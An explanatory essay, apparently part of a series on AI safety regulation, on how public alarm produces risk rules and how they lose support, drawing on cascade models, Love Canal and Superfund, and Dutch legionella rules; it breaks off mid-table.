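# Designing AI Safety Regulation to Survive Availability Cascades and Backlash

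## How alarm turns into rules, and how rules lose support

Although AI safety regulation is new, much of it follows a pattern familiar from older rules on chemicals, aircraft and nuclear power. An alarming event frightens the public, and officials write a rule while fear is high and few facts are available. Some of these rules cost more than they are worth, and legislators later cut them back. Others stay on the books for decades and do little good. When a danger never causes public alarm, officials tend to regulate it late or not at all.

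Researchers have mostly studied how alarm leads to rules separately from how rules lose support. Psychologists and economists explain how fear spreads, while political scientists follow laws after enactment and ask why some keep their support. Little of this work concerns AI, but an AI safety law has to get through both stages.

### Judging risk by what comes to mind

People seldom know the odds of a given danger, so they guess, and the guess depends heavily on how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) illustrates it with deer collisions. In 1996 American drivers hit deer about 500,000 times, and 100 people died. Americans nonetheless feared industrial waste dumps far more, which Kuran and Sunstein attribute to the news media running many stories about dumps and seldom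 mentioning deer.

The shortcut is often sensible, because few people have time to read toxicology and the incidents they remember are some guide to what can go wrong. It misleads them when the most memorable dangers are not the most common ones, and news outlets competing for an audience constantly make rare dangers memorable. People's reactions also depend on whether they can see what avoiding a risk would involve. They accept the risks of driving and X-rays because they know what giving them up would mean, but news stories rarely mention how much it costs to clean up a waste site. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, adds that people's existing outlook partly determines which examples come to mind.

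### How a belief snowballs

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it in public. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, a striking event usually starts the process, and informational and reputational cascades then sustain it. In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others appear to hold it, and set aside their own weaker evidence. In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief, or keep quiet about their doubts, to gain approval or avoid blame.

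An informational cascade can go wrong even when everyone in it is fully rational. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), sets out the standard model. Suppose the residents of a town decide, one after another, whether to sign a petition calling a local site dangerous. At the outset, the site is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each resident has one private clue, which points to the truth 70% of the time, and can see whether earlier residents signed but not what clues they had. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

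Ann goes first and follows her clue. Bob can infer Ann's clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

| Ann's clue | Bob's clue | Bob's coin | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | Both choose rightly | 49% |
| Right | Wrong | Lands right | Both choose rightly | 10.5% |
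| Right | Wrong | Lands wrong | They split | 10.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Lands right | They split | 10.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Lands wrong | Both choose wrongly | 10.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not needed | Both choose wrongly | 9% |

After two people, 59.5% of sequences have two right choices, 19.5% have two wrong ones, and 21% are undecided. If Ann and Bob agreed, Carol, who chooses third, does best to copy them even when her own clue points the other way, because Ann's clue and Bob's probable one outweigh hers. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her clue, so the next resident faces the same decision and copies too, as does everyone after that. If Ann and Bob split, their clues cancel and Carol is in the same position Ann was. The undecided share falls to 4.4% after four people and below 1% after six. In the long run, 75.3% of sequences end on the right answer and 24.7% on the wrong one.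 For a clue of accuracy *p*, the chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

A resident who ignored the neighbours would be right 70% of the time, so watching them adds only about five percentage points. If the residents had shared their clues, the later ones would almost certainly have reached the truth. More than half of the wrong lock-ins after two people (10.5 of the 19.5 percentage points) come from a single bad clue and an unlucky coin flip. The error can also run the other way, with residents dismissing the danger when the site really is poisonous.

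An early expert can make matters worse. If everyone knows that Ann's clue is slightly better than the rest, Bob copies her at once and the whole town ends up relying on her clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that in some courts, including the US Navy's, judges vote in reverse order of seniority, which limits this effect.

In the model, the hundredth resident, who sees that all 99 neighbours agree, should still be only about 75% confident that they are right. The implied 25% error rate applies to the model and doesn't predict how often a real town would be wrong. If one contrary clue of ordinary quality became public, confidence would fall to 57%, and the next resident would go back to relying on a private clue. This makes such cascades fragile. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues found that cascades collapse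 soon after forming and then form again. When a cascade reverses, it moves from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

Concern for reputation probably makes real cascades last. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity is much more robust in models where the group punishes dissent. Kuran and Sunstein describe how concern for reputation and reliance on what others say reinforce each other. A resident who doubts the danger says nothing for fear of seeming callous. The next resident hears only alarm, doesn't know that a neighbor has hidden doubts, and becomes convinced. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may also avoid saying so in case the public later decides otherwise, which Kuran and Sunstein call "reputational insurance". Their main example is Love Canal, the toxic-waste scare in New York State that led to the Superfund law of 1980.

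### Who starts cascades, and when they do good

Kuran and Sunstein use the term availability entrepreneur for anyone, on any side, who draws attention to certain examples to start or steer a cascade. Activists are the familiar case, but companies do it too. Businesses that want limits on lawsuits publicise the most outlandish jury awards, and after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill the oil and shipping industries answered environmental campaigners with reminders of past false alarms. Many entrepreneurs, perhaps most, believe what they say, because the availability heuristic affects them too. The richer side does not always win. A weak group with good timing can set off a cascade and look unbeatable afterwards, even though few would have predicted its success.

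Some of these campaigns do a great deal of good, because neglect reinforces itself just as alarm does. If listeners treat people who warn about global warming as fanatics, others who share the worry keep quiet, and their silence looks like evidence that there is little to worry about. A vivid campaign can break that silence. A cascade is therefore very weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Legislators need other evidence, whether the public is frightened or calm.

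### The risk-regulation reflex

Officials under this kind of pressure often show the risk-regulation reflex, a tendency to answer a risk or incident at once with a poorly weighed government measure. The term came out of a conference in The Hague in May 2010, and the Dutch Risk and Responsibility programme adopted it. The programme's definition, given in Van Tol's (2012) *Opening Editorial to the Special Issue on the Risk Regulation Reflex*, covers both hasty responses to incidents and a slower drift towards ever more far-reaching precautions. A cooling-off period before legislating might reduce haste, but it would not stop the drift. The harms Van Tol lists include less freedom for citizens and businesses and a resulting loss of government authority. Van Tol also cites work by Michel van Eeten and Frederic Bouder, which found that politicians tend to assume citizens will accept no risk, when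 citizens actually weigh a much broader range of moral considerations. Some of the public pressure that politicians respond to may therefore be mostly imagined.

### What happens when attention moves on

Public alarm usually fades before anyone has solved the problem. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, only some experts or interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are very confident that government can fix the problem quickly. Next, they learn that a fix would be expensive and that many people benefit from the arrangements behind the problem, as drivers do in the case of smog. Interest then declines, and a newer issue replaces it. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

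Downs also observed that conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than at the height of the alarm, and that the agencies and programmes governments set up at the peak almost always outlast it. A later test, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), found that government organisational activity peaks during the period of greatest public concern or just after it, so people writing rules have only a short time to act.

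Public support for protections can last after attention fades. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a polling review by the research institute Resources for the Future, found that Americans kept supporting environmental protection after pollution had largely dropped off their lists of the country's biggest problems.

Support can also fall because a policy has delivered what people asked for. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, notes that when people are surveyed on whether government should do more or less, their answers depend on what it already does. He writes this as *R* = *P*\* − *P*, where *P*\* is the level of policy the public wants, *P* is the current level, and *R* is how much more the public wants. When *P* rises and *P*\* stays the same, *R* falls, much as a thermostat shuts off the heat once the room is warm. Using American surveys and federal budgets from the 1970s to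 1991, Wlezien found that when appropriations for defence or for a set of social programmes went up, net support for further increases went down.

More recent work finds a weaker link between opinion and any one policy. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) studied opinion on education, health, welfare and the environment from 1973 to 2019. It found that the public responds to social spending as a whole and to the president's party, with less demand for spending under Democrats. Both studies concern budgets, so applying them to safety rules takes some guesswork. A rule has no yearly dollar figure for voters to follow, so these broad cues may matter even more. If so, a well-designed AI law could lose public support because of what government is doing in other areas.

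The thermostat also seems to fail when it would be most useful. *Negative feedback, political attention, and public policy*, a survey of local politicians in more than 90 Danish municipalities, found that they generally wanted smaller spending increases where past spending had been high. This effect weakened as political attention to an issue grew, and it disappeared when attention was high. If national legislators behave the same way, this restraint is absent during a scare and returns after the rule has become law.

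### Backlash

Backlash is organised opposition to a rule, or to the campaign behind it, that seeks to block, weaken, delay or repeal the rule. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, defines it more broadly to include any widely noticed resistance to a policy change. One example is a 1970s US safety rule that required new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. Consumers revolted. Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned backlash over domestic policy. Those from the 1960s were largely about civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade, immigration and much else. The number of articles partly reflects how much journalists like the word "backlash", but that is a weaker explanation for the wider range of subjects.

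Patashnik's book *Countermobilization* (2023) traces backlash to features of the policies themselves, such as the losses they impose and their tendency to overreach. Drafters can use this finding, along with an older one that Patashnik restates in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, that policies can also help themselves last once enacted. Backlash can be healthy when it punishes politicians who have gone beyond what voters want. It can also defeat worthwhile policies, and fear of it makes governments timid, which leads them to neglect problems. Outright repeal is less common than the public outcry suggests, because existing programmes are hard to dismantle.

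A backlash against a rule can also be an availability cascade, because opponents use the same tools as supporters. Kuran and Sunstein point out that critics of environmental regulation publicise scares that wasted money, while advocates publicise cases where the country acted too late.

### When a false alarm is worth having

Overreaction here means adopting a measure whose costs exceed its benefits when officials could have foreseen this at the time. That the feared event never came is not enough to show that a rule was an overreaction. Underreaction means failing to act, or acting too weakly or too late, when the evidence then available justified more. If a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss of *L*, and a measure would prevent a share *s* of that loss, the measure is worth having when its expected benefit, *p* × *s* × *L*, exceeds its cost. That cost has to include any new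 dangers the measure creates, since every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, as Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*.

This arithmetic can justify many false alarms. If a bird burns 100 calories each time it flees a noise, and one noise in 100 comes from a predator, it burns 10,000 calories fleeing 100 noises, 99 of them harmless. Fleeing every time is still worthwhile if being caught would do harm equivalent to losing more than 10,000 calories. Nesse (2018) uses these numbers in *The smoke detector principle*, with a lion as the possible predator, to explain why panic attacks and other bodily defences so often occur when there is no danger.

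The bird has advantages that a legislature lacks. Its escape works every time; if it worked only half the time, fleeing would be worthwhile only if being caught meant losing more than 20,000 calories. Its false alarms also end within seconds, whereas a law passed on a false alarm may last for decades, as Downs's point about surviving agencies implies. Frequent false alarms are therefore easiest to defend when the response imposes little burden and is easy to undo. Better information also helps, because a bird that can more clearly tell a predator from the wind makes fewer needless flights without being any less safe.

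### Three questions to ask of a rule

People who say that a rule "survived" or "worked" can mean quite different things, so it helps to ask three separate questions.

1. Did the rule stay in force?
2. Did its substance survive?
3. Did it reduce harm at a defensible cost?

Exemptions, delays and small budgets can strip a law of its substance even if nobody repeals it, so the answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no. Downs gives a mild example. In 1972 the Office of Economic Opportunity, created in the 1960s as part of the War on Poverty, still existed and had some successful programmes, but it had far less money than it would have needed to cut poverty decisively. Even when a rule keeps all its substance, the answer to the third question can be no because the danger was small to begin with.

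The third question is the hardest to answer for rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a decade without one is about 90% likely even if the rule does nothing. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the rule works, so the evidence has to come from near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) or from comparison with places that had no such rule.

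## Love Canal and the Superfund law of 1980

The Superfund law gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) money and authority to clean up the country's most dangerous abandoned waste sites. Congress passed it in 1980, after two years of alarm about Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Kuran and Sunstein present the episode as their most detailed example of an availability cascade leading to costly, misdirected law. The evidence for judging the case is much better now than in 1980, because researchers have since traced thousands of former residents and compared cleaned-up sites with similar sites that were not cleaned up.

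### From a buried canal to a federal law

Love Canal was an abandoned trench dug in the 1890s for a hydroelectric scheme. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, then covered it with soil and sold it to the local school board for $1. A school opened beside the dump in 1954, and a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up around the site.

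After several wet years, the canal overflowed in 1976. That year, a commission monitoring the Great Lakes found the insecticide Mirex in Lake Ontario fish, and state officials identified Love Canal as a major source. Local newspapers reported burnt children, nauseating smells and black sludge. Government tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The EPA confirmed the results in early 1978 but judged that the levels posed no threat.

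According to CHEJ's *Love Canal Factpack*, a campaigning organisation's account, a consultant had already advised containing the leak by covering the canal with clay, sealing off basement pumps and installing drains. The city did nothing except put window fans in a few contaminated homes.

In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife living nearby, read the newspaper stories and began going door to door with a petition. She became president of the homeowners' association and proved very good at holding reporters' attention. The campaigners once took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news.

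That August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared a public health emergency. He told residents to stay out of their basements and avoid eating anything from their gardens, and proposed temporarily moving 25 pregnant women and children under two. This half-measure made residents angrier, and they asked why the site was safe for everyone else if it endangered infants. Within days President Carter declared a federal emergency, and Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

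Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon suggested that officials had overstated the danger, and Carey softened his language. But in early 1979 Congress heard of new studies that reported very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease. Reviewers thoroughly discredited the data two years later.

The most damaging study came in 1980, when tests commissioned by the Justice Department found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked the results before the EPA could have other scientists review them, and in May the *New York Times* put them on its front page. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009) point out in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* that the study had no control group, that it relied on a small number of volunteers, and that laboratory staff knew whose samples they were examining. A later study that compared residents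 with people from another neighbourhood in the same county found no excess of abnormalities.

That same month, residents held two EPA officials hostage at the homeowners' association. Carter almost immediately ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Carey had appointed an expert panel earlier in the year to review the health evidence, and it endorsed none of the reports of serious harm. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that the panel's findings had no appreciable influence on events. Later in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for $1.6 billion in spending over five years.

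The EPA had started drafting an ambitious law on abandoned waste before Love Canal made headlines in 1978. Love Canal supplied the public support for it. In polls from the time, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action to find and clean up abandoned waste sites. Without the scare, Congress might have passed a smaller law, a later one or none at all.

### Where the cascade shows in the record

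Most residents could not judge the health risk for themselves and relied on what others told them, which was the informational side of the cascade. People who missed the first community meeting heard about it from neighbours. The health department handed out test results without explaining what the numbers meant, and one mother of three sick children broke down in tears when she read them. Another resident sobbed on national television after testers reported damage to her chromosomes. She had never analysed a water sample, and her fears came from acquaintances and the news.

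The reputational side appears mostly in how officials and sceptics behaved. Residents screamed at Carey that he was a murderer. Critics accused people who questioned the alarming studies of joining a cover-up. When Whalen called Love Canal a "modern day disaster", other officials agreed or said nothing. Even moderate press commentators favoured a massive clean-up and argued mainly about the details.

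It is harder to show that the silent officials privately disagreed. Kuran and Sunstein say people plainly concealed their real views at Love Canal, but they infer this from public conduct, and some officials may have been unsure. Their narrative also draws mainly on partisan sources, namely Gibbs's own books and one by Aaron Wildavsky, a critic of environmental scares.

Residents were also drawing on their own experience, not only copying one another. They had complained about chemical odours since the late 1950s, and there had been small fires and explosions before 1976. They had good first-hand evidence that chemicals were escaping but very little about whether the chemicals were making them ill, so on that question they relied on claims spread by the cascade.

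### What happened to the residents

Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They also doubted that contamination had occurred, citing a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater from the evacuated area and elsewhere.

In 1996 the New York State health department began tracing 6,181 former residents whom it had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, found that 725 of them had died by the end of 1996. That was 4% more than expected from death rates in the rest of the state (excluding New York City), with a 95% confidence interval from 4% fewer to 12% more. Living at Love Canal is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on overall mortality in those years.

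Some causes of death did stand out. Fatal heart attacks were 39% more common than in the state overall, but about as common as in surrounding Niagara County, which suggests a regional cause. Deaths from injuries, including suicides and car accidents, were 41% above the state rate, and nearly double it among women. Gensburg and colleagues could not tell whether chance, chemicals or psychological stress explained this, but if it was stress, the crisis itself may have done some of the harm.

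The cancer results were similar, with 304 cancers among 5,052 residents, about 5% fewer than expected. Bladder cancer was 44% more common than expected and kidney cancer 48% more common, but both results could easily be chance. Other research links these two cancers to chemicals like those in the dump. Residents exposed as children had much higher rates of bladder cancer, but this finding is based on only two cases.

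The clearest warning sign was in birth outcomes. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) covered 1,799 babies born to 980 women between 1960 and 1996. Babies born at Love Canal before the evacuations were significantly more likely to be premature than other babies in the state. Boys born to former residents between 1983 and 1996 had more birth defects than expected, though this could be chance. Earlier tests of stored blood had found higher levels of two of the chemicals in people who lived closest to the canal, so there is now less reason to doubt that contamination occurred.

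Both sides read these studies as they had read the earlier ones. *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, took them as proof that the sceptics were right. Gibbs accused the health department of a "final whitewash", as Scott (2008) reported in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*. *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009) criticises the studies more cautiously, noting that the residents were still fairly young in 1996 and that nobody had measured their exposure before 1978, so the researchers had to estimate it from where people lived. Errors in those estimates could hide a real effect.

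Kuran and Sunstein were largely right that the most frightening claims were false. They also wrote that follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends, but that no longer holds for premature births.

### Were the clean-ups worth the money?

Even if Love Canal was less dangerous than people believed, the law it inspired could have been worthwhile, because it covered many other sites. Two groups of economists have used house prices to test whether it was, on the theory that people will pay more to live near a site once it is clean.

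*Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (Greenstone and Gallagher 2005) relies on how the EPA chose its first Superfund sites. By the early 1980s, people had referred 14,697 sites to the agency, which narrowed them down to the 690 worst and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. It had money for 400 clean-ups, so it set the cut-off at the 400th score, 28.5. Nobody knew the cut-off during scoring, and the scores were crude, so sites just above and just below it probably posed similar risks. The 290 unfunded sites therefore show roughly what would have happened at the other 400 without Superfund.

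By 2000, house prices, rents, construction and population did not differ detectably between areas near the two groups of sites. The average clean-up cost $43 million, and Greenstone and Gallagher concluded that the local benefits were probably far smaller.

Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2011), in *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values?*, argue that this method missed gains. The earlier study combined the effect of putting a site on the Superfund list, which can lower prices by publicizing the danger, with the effect of finishing the clean-up, which tends to raise them. It also used median prices over areas several miles wide, which can hide price changes among the cheaper houses that tend to be closest to a dump. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins used data for individual blocks and found that completed clean-ups raised house values by 19% within one kilometre and by 5.8% within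 three.

Although their data are finer, they measured completed clean-ups and so could no longer rely on the arbitrary cut-off to make the comparison fair. Neighbourhoods where the work finished sooner may have differed in other ways. But Cassidy, Hill and Ma (2022), in *Who Benefits from Hazardous Waste Cleanups?*, found a similar pattern under a different federal waste law, with gains close to the sites and mainly among cheaper homes. Some local benefit therefore seems likely.

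A 19% gain in house prices doesn't necessarily cover the cost of a clean-up. If every house within a kilometre were worth $100,000, it would take about 2,260 of them to produce $43 million in gains. Some sites have that many houses nearby, but others have very few. House prices also reflect what buyers believe about a risk, so if a scare has made buyers too afraid, part of the rise after a clean-up comes from that fear fading.

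Health data avoid this problem. Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011), in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, studied births between 1989 and 2003 to mothers living within five kilometres of a Superfund site in five large states. They compared births before and after clean-up, and used mothers living two to five kilometres away to account for other changes over time. Living within two kilometres of a site before clean-up was associated with a 20–25% higher risk of birth defects. If 2% of babies would otherwise have a defect, for example, the rate near a site would be 2.4–2.5%. Kuran and Sunstein's comparison of Superfund with other ways of preventing deaths leaves out harm to babies who survive.

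Greenstone and Gallagher cite a much bleaker estimate by Viscusi and Hamilton, that preventing one case of cancer cost more than $6 billion at the median level of site spending. Greenstone and Gallagher distrust such figures because they depend on uncertain guesses about which chemicals reach people and how toxic they are.

Together, the studies suggest that Superfund helps some people who live very close to waste sites, but probably costs too much at many of them. Kuran and Sunstein also argue that the government would have saved far more lives by spending the money on improving diet and exercise. They may be right, but they cite only how many people die from poor diet and lack of exercise, and give no evidence of how many of those deaths a campaign would prevent.

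It is even harder to say that Congress should have known better. In 1980 it had reasons to doubt the worst claims about Love Canal, but scientists knew little about thousands of other sites or the chemicals in them. The alarm led Congress to create the programme, and the EPA then used risk scores, though crude ones, to decide which sites came first.

### How the law held up

Superfund has outlasted the alarm over Love Canal. Congress added $6.9 billion in 1986 and $5.1 billion in 1990. By 2005 the federal government had spent about $35 billion, but work was unfinished at roughly half of the nearly 1,600 listed sites. The Associated Press (2004) reported that Love Canal came off the list in 2004.

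The Superfund law outlasted its original funding. Taxes on chemicals, petroleum and corporate income supplied most of the money at first, but Congress let them expire at the end of 1995. After that the programme relied mainly on general government revenue (Congressional Research Service, 2025), which shifted much of the cost from industry to taxpayers at large.

Congress brought two of the taxes back a quarter-century later. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 restored the chemicals tax through 2031, at twice the old rates. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 revived the petroleum tax at 16.4 cents a barrel, up from 9.7 cents, this time with no expiry date.

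The 2021 law also provided $3.5 billion for clean-ups. In the following year, the agency cleared a backlog of 49 sites (EPA, 2025). New construction work at those sites had been waiting for money, even though the Superfund law was in full force.

### Slowing the next cascade

Kuran and Sunstein propose several ways to protect government from future scares. They want outside scientists to review the evidence behind new regulations, and agencies to weigh costs against benefits. Such analysis can support stricter rules as well as weaker ones. It strengthened the case for removing lead from petrol. It also helped defeat a plan to require separate safety seats for young children on aircraft, because the extra cost would have led some families to drive instead, which is more dangerous.

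They also suggest a public website, ideally run by an independent organisation, that lists the latest estimates for many risks, with a simple summary on top and technical detail underneath. During Love Canal, both Gibbs and the sceptics could have posted their evidence there, and anonymous surveys could have revealed doubts that people were afraid to voice.

Kuran and Sunstein also propose a new congressional committee that would rank risks across all fields and have a say over both laws and budgets. They think such a committee might well have made Superfund smaller. Within the executive branch, they want either a stronger role for the White House office that reviews regulations or a group of trained risk managers shielded from sudden public pressure. These officials would move resources from small dangers to large ones, including dangers the public ignores.

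The events at Love Canal cast doubt on the milder remedies. The chromosome study leaked before the EPA's planned review. An expert panel did examine the health evidence, but hardly anyone listened. Gibbs and her allies dismissed technical explanations as "a bunch of baloney", so they might not have trusted a government-backed website either. A committee with control over money would have been harder to ignore.

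The committee could also have blocked a useful law. Kuran and Sunstein themselves say that publicity was crucial to passing the law, which the EPA was already drafting. A committee strong enough to resist a false alarm could also resist a justified one, and industry lobbyists would have reason to encourage that. Kuran and Sunstein expect such lobbying but hope that published rankings of risks would make special pleading easier to spot.

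### Whose view of risk should count?

The psychologist Paul Slovic, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others object to treating public fear mainly as a mistake. Experts often measure a risk by the number of deaths it is likely to cause. Other people also care whether the victims chose the risk, whether they can control it, and who profits from it. Someone who worries more about a chemical dump than about a bad diet may know which kills more people and still think it worse for a company to endanger a family than for adults to endanger themselves. Handing such decisions to insulated experts would disregard these values.

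Kuran and Sunstein accept part of this argument. They say a government need not put regulating bicycles ahead of regulating coal-fired power stations, even if regulating bicycles would save more lives. But they reply that apparently richer public reasoning often rests on false information spread by a cascade. Values should shape policy when people have thought them through and would still hold them after learning the facts. Researchers have to find out case by case how often public fear passes this test.

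Some of the beliefs at Love Canal are easy to sort this way. The belief that the dump had damaged residents' chromosomes was a claim about facts, and better research failed to support it. The view that the chemical industry should pay to clean up chemical waste is a judgement about fairness that doesn't depend on the cancer rate.

The difficult cases mix the two. Kuran and Sunstein concede that scientists sometimes have to make contested assumptions to assess a risk, such as how cautious to be when data are missing. The estimate for bladder cancer among former residents ranges from 9% fewer cases than normal to more than twice as many. One parent could stay and another could leave without either misunderstanding that evidence.

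## Dutch legionella rules and a comparison of 23 government responses

In 1999 Dutch ministers responded to an outbreak of legionnaires' disease in eight days, whereas Congress had taken two years to respond to the alarm over Love Canal. Legionnaires' disease is a severe pneumonia that people catch by breathing in water droplets containing *Legionella* bacteria. Unlike at Love Canal, the danger was beyond doubt, because 31 people had died and about 200 had fallen ill. Even so, the government later narrowed its new rules, and the episode became a standard example in a Dutch programme on how officials respond to risk.

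### Eight days to a rule

The victims caught the disease in February at the West-Friese Flora, a flower show in Bovenkarspel. On 15 March the health minister, Els Borst, and the environment minister, Jan Pronk, told parliament about the outbreak, and eight days later they announced their measures. Everyone who ran a shared water system had to analyse the risk of legionella, write a plan to control it, keep a logbook, take regular samples and report any contamination. According to the case files in *Analyse casusmateriaal onderzoek 'De risicoregelreflex ontleed'* (Pröpper, Smulders and colleagues, 2014), the ministers had not worked out the costs or benefits of the measures, or consulted the institutions that would carry them out.

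The two ministers disagreed. Pronk said that the Netherlands had to become free of legionella. Borst, a doctor, later recalled calling this an illusion because the bacteria are everywhere. She also recalled arguing against spending hundreds of millions on symbolic politics. Once the rules took effect, doctors called them a waste of money, and the four largest cities called them unworkable, expensive and ineffective.

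In 2003 the public health institute RIVM concluded that the threat was too limited to justify a compulsory risk analysis for every owner. *Regulering toezicht en de risico regel reflex* (2014), a Dutch paper on regulation and oversight, gives RIVM's estimate that general measures against legionella cost between €100,000 and €1 million per quality-adjusted life year. A quality-adjusted life year is one year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. If each of the 31 people who died lost ten such years, preventing an outbreak of that size would cost between €31 million and €310 million by RIVM's estimate.

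RIVM put this figure in the same range as that of brain surgery for malignant tumours, which hospitals still perform, so the figure alone does not prove that the rules were wasteful. But it is a reason to ask whether every building needed the same rules. The government decided that not every building did, and kept the duty to write a risk analysis and a control plan only for institutions with a higher risk.

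Borst's warning suggests that ministers could have foreseen in 1999 that the rules would be excessive, although Borst described the warning only afterwards. The disease was familiar, with about 800 cases a year, so no new hazard forced them to act before estimating the cost. Research bodies had long been asking for stronger measures, and Borst had helped write such advice as a member of the Health Council. The government may well have done too little about a known disease before the outbreak, as well as too much afterwards.

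### The Risk and Responsibility programme

During a parliamentary debate in 2009–2010, members asked for an up-to-date view of safety risks and who should be responsible for them. The interior ministry responded with the Risk and Responsibility programme. The programme's slides, *Dutch Risk and Responsibility Programme*, list the legionella rules as "draconic regulation" that cost businesses and government hundreds of millions of euros. They also mention a fire at a detention centre built from temporary units, which led to a costly overhaul that included permanent prison buildings. In both cases officials felt that something had to be done, and took this to mean eliminating the risk completely.

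*The Dutch Risk and Responsibility Programme* (2012) explains that the programme built on British work. An influential British report, *Whose risk is it anyway?* (2006), had already examined disproportionate responses to incidents. The Dutch organisers doubted that better risk analysis would be enough. In their slides on the 2010 conference that launched the programme, they complained that politics and the media set the rules of the game and that the word "safety" overrides every other consideration.

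By 2014 the programme had collected many striking examples of overreaction and many hunches about their causes. But studying overreactions alone cannot reveal their causes, because the same pressures may be present when officials respond sensibly. The ministry therefore commissioned a study that included both overreactions and sensible responses.

### How the study sorted its cases

Pröpper, Smulders and Litjens (2014), in *De risicoregelreflex ontleed*, describe the path from a risk to an overreaction as a chain with five links.

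1. An incident, crisis, study or publication draws attention to a risk.
2. Victims, inspectors, interest groups or the media take it up, sometimes exaggerating or distorting it.
3. The risk reaches the political agenda, along with the idea that government must do something.
4. Officials adopt a measure after only limited analysis. This is the reflex itself.
5. The measure turns out well or badly.

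A case can skip a link, for instance when a minister acts on an internal report before the public has heard of the problem. The chain can also stop at any point. Demands on government tend to narrow as the chain proceeds. People may start by asking for help with their own solution and end up insisting on one particular measure.

The fourth link concerns how well officials weighed a decision, regardless of how long they took. Pröpper and colleagues could find no sensible limit on the speed of a decision, because procedures differ so much between fields. They therefore asked whether officials had stated what level of risk was acceptable, considered who should deal with the risk, and looked at what government was already doing. They also checked whether officials had examined the measure's effectiveness, alternatives, costs and side effects, and involved everyone concerned.

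A measure turned out badly if it missed its goal, cost too much for what it achieved, put an unfair share of the burden on one group or clashed with other policies. It counted as an overreaction only if officials had also weighed it poorly. If they had weighed it properly and it still failed, the study assumed they could not have foreseen the failure. A poorly weighed measure that worked counted as a good reflex.

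| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequately weighed | 16 cases | None |
| Poorly weighed | 1 case | 6 cases (overreactions) |

The six overreactions were the legionella rules and measures on benefit fraud, high-voltage power lines, rail signals, asbestos in schools and waste-paper collection. They differed enormously in scale, but a count of cases gives the waste-paper measures the same weight as the legionella rules. The waste-paper case began when two students in flip-flops jumped onto the back of a collection lorry in Maastricht and got hurt. The city made safety training and protective clothing compulsory for volunteers, but at first paid for only five people per club. When the clubs complained that they would earn almost nothing from collecting paper, the city quickly corrected the mistake by agreeing to pay for 15, at a total cost of €45,000.

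The power-line case cost far more. Research suggested that living under the lines might cause one extra case of childhood leukaemia every two years, though the causal link was uncertain. The government offered to buy out people living directly under them and planned to move many lines underground, at an estimated cost of €500 million. Pröpper and colleagues put the benefit at no more than one year of life gained every two years. That looks like a mistake, since a child who dies of leukaemia loses decades of life. Their verdict still holds after correcting this. If the lines would otherwise have stood for 50 years, the money would prevent at most 25 cases, at a cost of at least €20 million each.

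The minister said that the aim was to relieve residents and that their safety was not at stake. Whether their peace of mind was worth €500 million is a political judgement as well as a calculation. Van Tol (2014), in *Omgaan met de risico-regelreflex*, accepts that a political decision can differ from what is proportionate on the numbers. Whether researchers call a measure an overreaction therefore depends partly on which benefits they count.

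### What set the overreactions apart

Pröpper and colleagues drew on earlier research to list 43 factors that might encourage or restrain the reflex. For each case, they gave each factor 3 points if it pushed towards the reflex, 1 if it pushed against it, and 2 if it played no role or the evidence was mixed. They based the scores on what the people involved believed at the time, reasoning that officials act on the pressure they feel, whether or not it is real.

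Nine factors differed significantly between the six overreactions and the other 17 cases. The study also compared each group of factors as a whole.

| Group of factors | Individual factors linked to overreaction | Was the whole group linked? |
|---|---|---|
| How people judged the risk | A known measure would greatly reduce it | No |
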